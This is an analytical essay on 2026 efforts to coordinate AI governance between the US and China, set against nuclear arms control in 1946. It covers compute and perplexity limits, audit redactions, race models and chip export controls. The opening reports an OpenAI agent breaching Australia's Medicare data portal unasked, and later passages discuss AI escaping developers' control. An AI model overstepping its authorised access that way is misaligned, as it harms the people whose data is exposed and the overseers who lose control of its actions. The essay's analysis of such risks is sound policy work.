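In 2026 governments had real examples, not just forecasts, of AI doing things nobody had asked for. In June an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not find out until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Qing Yuan's essay mentions other cases, including attacks in which criminals used AI against water and electricity systems in several cities.

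Some evidence suggests that incidents affected what governments would agree to. The US–China channel came in the same month that Australia learned of the breach, after weeks of calls by prominent people for stricter rules. The Paris Call includes shared alerts about serious incidents, and Guterres asked countries to be more open about incidents and near misses. Within about two months, three efforts with different participants had all included the idea of warning one another. But this evidence is only about timing, and Trump and Xi had been discussing AI since at least their May meeting, before the Medicare breach.

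After nuclear scares, governments have also tended to agree on ways to warn each other. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1986, five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded, countries adopted a convention that requires governments to report nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. Both measures were worth having, and they were quick to negotiate because a country that promises to report an accident doesn't have to give up any weapons or reactors or admit inspectors.

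The incidents do not seem to have moved governments further than that. Trump was reluctant about guardrails and opposed global rules at about the same time as Australia's discovery or after it, and the United States stayed out of the Paris Call two months later. Australia began planning stricter rules of its own, which did not require other countries' agreement.

Nobody could reasonably expect a minor breach of a health portal to have the effect of a near takeover, and Hinton gave no date, so the record to 2026 cannot refute him. But a warning that AI is escaping control may leave very little time to negotiate, and the Medicare case is discouraging because the Australian government learned of the breach only after about three months. A channel between Washington and Beijing would not have alerted Australia, and it can carry a warning only after a company has noticed what its AI has done and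 told its own government.

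## Verification, first-mover advantage and distrust in AI

The United States and China can warn each other about accidents without inspecting each other's computers. But if they agreed to limit the models their companies train, each would want to know whether the other was secretly exceeding the limit. In 1946, planners hoped to solve the same problem for atomic bombs by controlling uranium. Most proposals for AI would control compute instead.

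### Compute as a counterpart to uranium

Companies train large AI models by running huge amounts of data through specialised chips, which adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts the data well. Engineers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments should be able to stop any training run above an agreed number of FLOP. The paper favours this over testing finished models because tests can miss dangers nobody has thought of, and a compute limit applies before the model exists.

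Regulatory proposals often include thresholds of 10²⁵ FLOP for a training run and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for a cluster of chips. Suppose that one chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. A cluster at the threshold would have 100,000 chips and draw 140 megawatts, enough for roughly 100,000 American homes. Satellite images could show the building under construction, and the power company would certainly know about it.

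If the chips do useful work 40 percent of the time, that cluster could finish a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days. But 3,000 chips could finish it in just over three months, using about 4 megawatts, no more than many factories use. Governments could therefore find the largest AI projects more easily than the Americans could have found a Soviet bomb plant in 1946, but a smaller project could hide among ordinary businesses.

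Chips are in some ways easier to account for than uranium. Surveyors had to search for ore underground, while a few factories make most of the best chips and could number each one. Chips also go out of date within several years, so a register of new ones would soon cover most of the useful supply. However, a data centre training a dangerous model looks much the same from outside as one recommending videos. Inspectors would have the problem Lilienthal's consultants described, of finding a plant without knowing what its owner was doing with it.

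Al Ramiah and colleagues list eleven mechanisms, mostly taken from earlier work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Some would track chips from the factory to the buyer, check who the buyers are, and later confirm that the chips are where the buyers said they would be. Others would change the hardware. A chip might stop after a set amount of work, run only while its owner held a valid licence, or connect only to a fixed group of other chips, so nobody could assemble a larger cluster.

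| What to watch | How | How ready it is | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | A register, and checks on buyers | Could start from existing trade controls | Smuggled chips and those sold earlier |
| Data centres | Satellites, power records and visits | Usable now for the largest sites | Small sites, and what the chips are doing |
| Chips in use | Built-in limits and licences | Needs new hardware | Older chips |
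| Training methods | Auditors who read code and data | Possible if companies agree | Anything the company hides from them |

Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that some mechanisms, especially the hardware changes, are not ready to use, and they do not assume that governments have the will to adopt any of them. One of the researchers works for PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI. Their work shows that people have thought out a design, but nobody has tried it against a government determined to cheat.

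### Better methods and copied weights

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. If the compute needed halved every year, a run that took 3,000 chips today would take 375 in three years. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts regularly lower the limit, using broad tests of ability to decide by how much. The European Commission can already update the thresholds in the EU's AI law without a full vote of Parliament. The United States and China have no authority above them that could do the same, so they would have to negotiate every revision.

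Chips are a weaker barrier than uranium was, because a good enough idea can make up for having fewer chips, and a researcher can take that idea abroad without any equipment.

A trained model is a file, so a thief can copy its weights and leave the original in place, whereas stealing plutonium reduces the owner's stock. If a country promised to delete a model, inspectors could watch it erase one copy and still not know whether there were others. Running a hidden copy on a large scale would take a lot of chips, so a register of chips would help a little, but not much if a few copies of the model were enough to do serious harm.

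### The proposal to limit perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026) that AI developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. This would measure what the chips had produced instead of how heavily they had been used.

A language model predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. If it gives probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N to the tokens that actually come next, its perplexity is

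exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N).

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity. Researchers often use its logarithm, which they call the loss.

Pachocki wanted developers to commit to common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring what AI does. Unlike a limit on compute, these limits would still apply to a company that found a way to use fewer chips.

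OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on some of its own computer code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. OpenAI admits that it tested the models on a small amount of data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the sudden change may be an artefact of the measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts it.

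Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but thought loss had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It misses much of what makes a model capable, and companies could easily game it. It also describes only pretraining, the first stage of training. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a good score. A limit on loss would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan would not want because it brings alignment problems of its own.

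The later stage matters a lot. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, according to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to estimate the effect from models whose weights anyone can download. At a fixed perplexity, these models improved 52 percent as fast as the best of them did overall (likely range 35 to 75 percent). If the leading companies' models behave the same way, a limit on perplexity would cut the speed of progress by roughly half at most. Ivanov is not sure that they do, particularly once a limit has pushed companies to look for other improvements.

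Gaming a perplexity limit would be harder to prevent. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It could be very capable, yet its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite. That trick would be easy to notice, but to catch subtler ones, auditors would have to read the company's training methods and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities the company had concealed.

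Larsen and his colleagues also worry that a company could keep inventing better methods while the limit held, leave them unused, and then catch up very quickly if it broke the limit or governments relaxed it. Rivals might steal the methods in the meantime. The consultants of 1946 had hoped for at least a year's warning after a country seized an atomic plant. A company with a stock of unused methods might give only as much warning as the length of its next training run.

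Larsen and colleagues still support the idea and think companies could improve the rules as they went. They would like a reasonable third party to judge whether companies were complying, but Pachocki did not name one. OpenAI's proposal is also for developers. It could be a useful start among American companies, but it includes no way for the American and Chinese governments to check figures from each other's companies.

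### What METR could not publish

AI audits create a new form of the transparency–security trade-off, because an auditor who reads a company's training methods could help a rival copy them.

Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that a small team from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The team saw internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

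Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company explains in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

This was a voluntary review by a friendly organisation, and METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence. In that sense it worked rather like Coe and Vaynman's neutral monitor. But outsiders could not check its conclusions well. The estimated acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how analysts treated the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models. An American reader may trust METR about what outsiders can't check, but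 a Chinese official would have to trust an American organisation's account of an American company's secrets, much as Moscow would have had to trust the Atomic Development Authority.

Some disclosure is still possible despite the trade-off. Pachocki conceded that publishing OpenAI's perplexity figures would show competitors more clearly where it stood, but thought that shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it. A curve on a graph reveals much less than the methods that produced it, so a rival can also verify much less from it. Counting chips is also fairly safe for the country being inspected, but inspectors learn little from it about what that country's researchers have found.

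Verification therefore looks easier for AI than for the bomb if the aim is to find a few enormous projects in the next few years, but harder if the agreement must also cover small projects, stolen models and new methods, or last for decades.

### A race without a plateau

By the 1970s another hundred warheads made little difference to the United States or the Soviet Union, since each could already ruin the other after suffering an attack. Nobody has identified a level of AI capability at which a country could safely ignore a rival's lead. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look for lessons in nuclear history, several of which address this problem. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. They think a broad agreement on AI is unlikely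 until the major powers share some idea of what stability between them would mean.

AI might even make a lead grow. Suppose one country is six months ahead of another when its AI doubles the speed of its research. By the time the other country reaches the same point, the leader has made as much progress as used to take twelve months. The gap in ability has doubled, although the follower is still six months behind on the calendar. If research keeps speeding up, the gap keeps widening.

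METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot judge how thorough it was. Progress could still slow for an unforeseen reason. Theft can also shrink a lead. Hatz cites Ord's work on how Soviet spies got past the Manhattan Project's security, which concludes that important ideas about AI would leak too and that rivals would stay close behind. That would reduce the advantage of being first, but it would also leave the leader little time to make its AI safe before someone caught up.

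Some strategists hope that deterrence can replace the missing plateau. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a scheme called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals could attack the data centres and other infrastructure behind any attempt to dominate the world with superintelligence. The threat of this might deter a country from trying, as long as its data centres stayed vulnerable. Baum and colleagues suggest nearly the reverse, that rival AI powers might coexist in relative peace if threats of retaliation kept their AI infrastructure safe from attack. Both schemes need a country to recognise in time what its rival is doing, so neither avoids the problem of verification. A government that expected sabotage would also have a good reason to hide its data centres.

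Commercial value increases the reward for being first in AI. Nobody could sell an atomic bomb to the public, and in 1946 atomic electricity was still a hope. Companies already sell AI to businesses and individuals, and a better model can bring in more customers even if it has no military use. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published in November 2026, argues for limits on superintelligence but also gives the reasons to keep developing AI. It describes AI as a source of new businesses, medical treatments and national security, and acknowledges that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems. A government that stopped its companies from developing AI would give up these benefits if its rival did not stop too.

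First-mover advantage probably makes international cooperation harder for AI than it was for the bomb, unless leaders believe that the winner of the race would lose control of the AI it built.

### When the danger is losing control

Geoffrey Hinton's argument that governments will cooperate works well if anyone who builds a superintelligence is sure to lose control of it, but most leaders will probably be less than certain that they would lose control.

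To see how much this uncertainty matters in the model of two states, let q be a leader's estimate of the chance that those who build the most powerful AI will keep control of it. The scores are again invented. If both states refrain, each scores 4. A state that builds alone scores 5 if it keeps control and 0 if it does not, so its expected score is 5q. If both build, each has an expected score of 2q. A state that refrains while its rival builds scores 0.

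If p is the probability that the rival refrains, a state can expect 4p from refraining. From building it can expect 5qp + 2q(1 − p), or 2q + 3qp. Refraining is at least as good only when 4p ≥ 2q + 3qp, which means that

p ≥ 2q / (4 − 3q).

| Believed chance that builders keep control (q) | Confidence in the rival needed to refrain (p) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.74 |
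| 0.8 | 1 |
| 0.9 | No amount is enough |

Hinton's case is the top row, where a state needs no trust in its rival to refrain. At q = 0.5, a state should refrain if it sees at least a 40 percent chance that its rival will. A leader who puts q at 0.8 sees a one in five chance of losing control of the AI, but would still refrain only if certain that the rival would too. Above 0.8, a leader would build the AI even if certain that the rival would refrain. Two governments could therefore sincerely sign a declaration that AI might be catastrophic and both go on building it.

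Losing control of AI might be far worse than letting a rival win. Suppose both states lose 10 points if either state's AI escapes, even if the other refrained from building. The condition then becomes p ≥ 2q / (14 − 13q). At q = 0.8, the confidence a state needs falls from 100 to 44 percent. A worse disaster therefore makes cooperation easier here, whereas extra danger made it harder in one version of the bomb model. Even so, a leader who put the chance of losing control below about 7 percent would always build.

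Cooperation can also fail if only one government is confident. Suppose one government puts q at 0.9 and its rival puts it at 0.3. The confident government builds. Its rival can then expect 0 from refraining and 0.6 from building, so it builds too, although it thinks both will probably lose control. This assumes that a second builder adds no danger. If racing makes both less careful, the rival might do better to refrain.

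In this model, safety research makes AI safer but can also make states less willing to refrain from building it. If it raises q from 0.5 to 0.8, the trust that a state needs before it will refrain rises from 40 percent to certainty. Hatz reports a similar result from Stafford and colleagues, who found that investment in safety can increase risk by encouraging competitors to use less mature systems sooner. This is a poor reason to avoid safety research, since governments may build AI anyway, but partial success in safety could weaken the case for a treaty.

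Inspectors could help the confident governments. At q = 0.9, a state that cheats while its rival refrains can expect a payoff of 4.5 if nobody notices, and 1.8 if inspectors catch it early enough for the rival to build too. Keeping the agreement is worth 4, so the state does better by keeping it once the chance of being caught is above about 19 percent. In the version of the bomb game with the same prizes, the threshold was one in three. A modest fear of losing control might therefore let an agreement work with less verification, though it would still need some.

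Much therefore depends on what leaders believe about q, which they have no accepted way to measure. Kaplan, who helps run one of the leading companies, writes of "our uncertainties about alignment". People who think q is very low are less likely to start or join such a company, so the experts who know the technology best may be more confident than experts in general. A government that relies on them for advice could easily come to share their confidence.

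### Chips, distillation and suspicion

The United States tries to slow Chinese AI by limiting China's access to advanced chips, but Chinese companies could get around the limits by renting computing time in other countries. An American rule restricting this took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres that use advanced chips now need a licence to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the American government fears buyers there will divert them, though many American-owned businesses are exempt.

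The American export control agency, BIS (2026), says the rule is meant to close a way around existing restrictions and that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had also proposed the AI incident channel to China. Washington may see no conflict between these policies, since a country can want both fewer accidents and a larger lead. But they could easily look to Beijing like an offer to cooperate only if China stays behind. Qing Yuan's essay in *Qiushi* had objected to export controls that same week.

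To enforce chip controls, American officials have to learn who buys chips, where the chips go and who uses them, which is much of what a treaty's inspectors would need to know. But if inspectors had a register of where China's chips are, Washington would also learn from it which suppliers to cut off. Stalin had a similar reason to keep foreign surveyors from learning how little uranium he had. The controls also give China another reason to make its own chips, in factories that American officials would find harder to monitor.

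The order of the stages could be as hard to settle as it was in 1946. China might ask the United States to lift its controls on chip exports before inspectors entered Chinese data centres, while the United States might want the inspections first. If the deal then collapsed, neither country could take back what it had given up, whether chips already sold to China or information the inspectors had gathered.

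The US government's main complaint against Chinese developers is about distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

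Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, Reuters reports in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese companies called it one factor among several. The public evidence does not settle how much it contributed, but an American official who thinks China advances mainly by copying may expect better security to preserve the lead, and so see less need for an agreement. That official would also be unlikely to want Chinese inspectors to see American training methods.

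The Americans had a comparable shock in 1946, when they learned of the Soviet spy ring in Canada. Distillation differs because a company can do much of it without spies, through a service its rival sells to the public. American companies can try to block suspicious customers, but the only complete protection is to stop selling access, which would mean giving up their business.

The United States and China probably distrust each other less than Truman and Stalin did, since Trump and Xi at least discuss AI directly. But their governments' quarrels are largely about AI and the chips it runs on, so more progress in AI may worsen those quarrels.

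### Private developers

Private companies, which the planners of 1946 did not have to deal with in the same way, make an agreement easier in some respects. Pachocki and Kaplan could publish their measurements within two weeks of each other without waiting for a treaty, and Anthropic could give METR access. Companies that try out limits and auditors among themselves may give governments methods that already work.

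But private companies also make it harder for a government to promise restraint. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump had executives sign in September 2026, is a set of voluntary safety commitments from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Altman later cited the accord as a reason for companies to discuss perplexity, so it may lead to something firmer. For now, it gives Beijing little evidence that Washington would stop an American company from training a more powerful model.

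More developers also mean more chances for someone to cheat. If each of six companies has a 90 percent chance of keeping a promise, and they decide independently, the chance that all six keep it is 0.9⁶, or about 53 percent. In the first version of the model, a rival government that puts q at 0.5 needs a 40 percent chance, so it would still hold back. At q = 0.6 it would need about 55 percent, so it would build. The companies' own government could improve the odds by making the promise a law and enforcing it, but it would then be restraining companies it also relies on to keep the country ahead.

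### No Hiroshima

Everyone who negotiated in 1946 had seen photographs of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. No AI accident has caused comparable destruction. By the reasoning Arthur Compton used in 1945, leaders may not take the loss of control over AI seriously until it has done terrible harm somewhere. Without such an event, one government can easily put q at 0.5 and another at 0.9.

Hiroshima frightened people, but it also proved that the bomb worked and prompted Stalin's crash programme. If AI won a war for one country, its rivals would probably conclude that it worked and rush to build their own. An AI that escaped from its developers would instead show that they had failed to get what they wanted. That might lower q for every government at once, which makes agreement easier in the model. The escape would have to be serious enough to convince governments with money and power at stake, yet leave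 them able to prevent another.

Leaders have some warning even without a disaster. A worried reader can conclude from OpenAI's published loss curve that AI is advancing faster than anyone can learn to monitor it. But an official in Washington could conclude from the same curve that this is the worst time to give up the lead, and an official in Beijing that China has to catch up while it still can.
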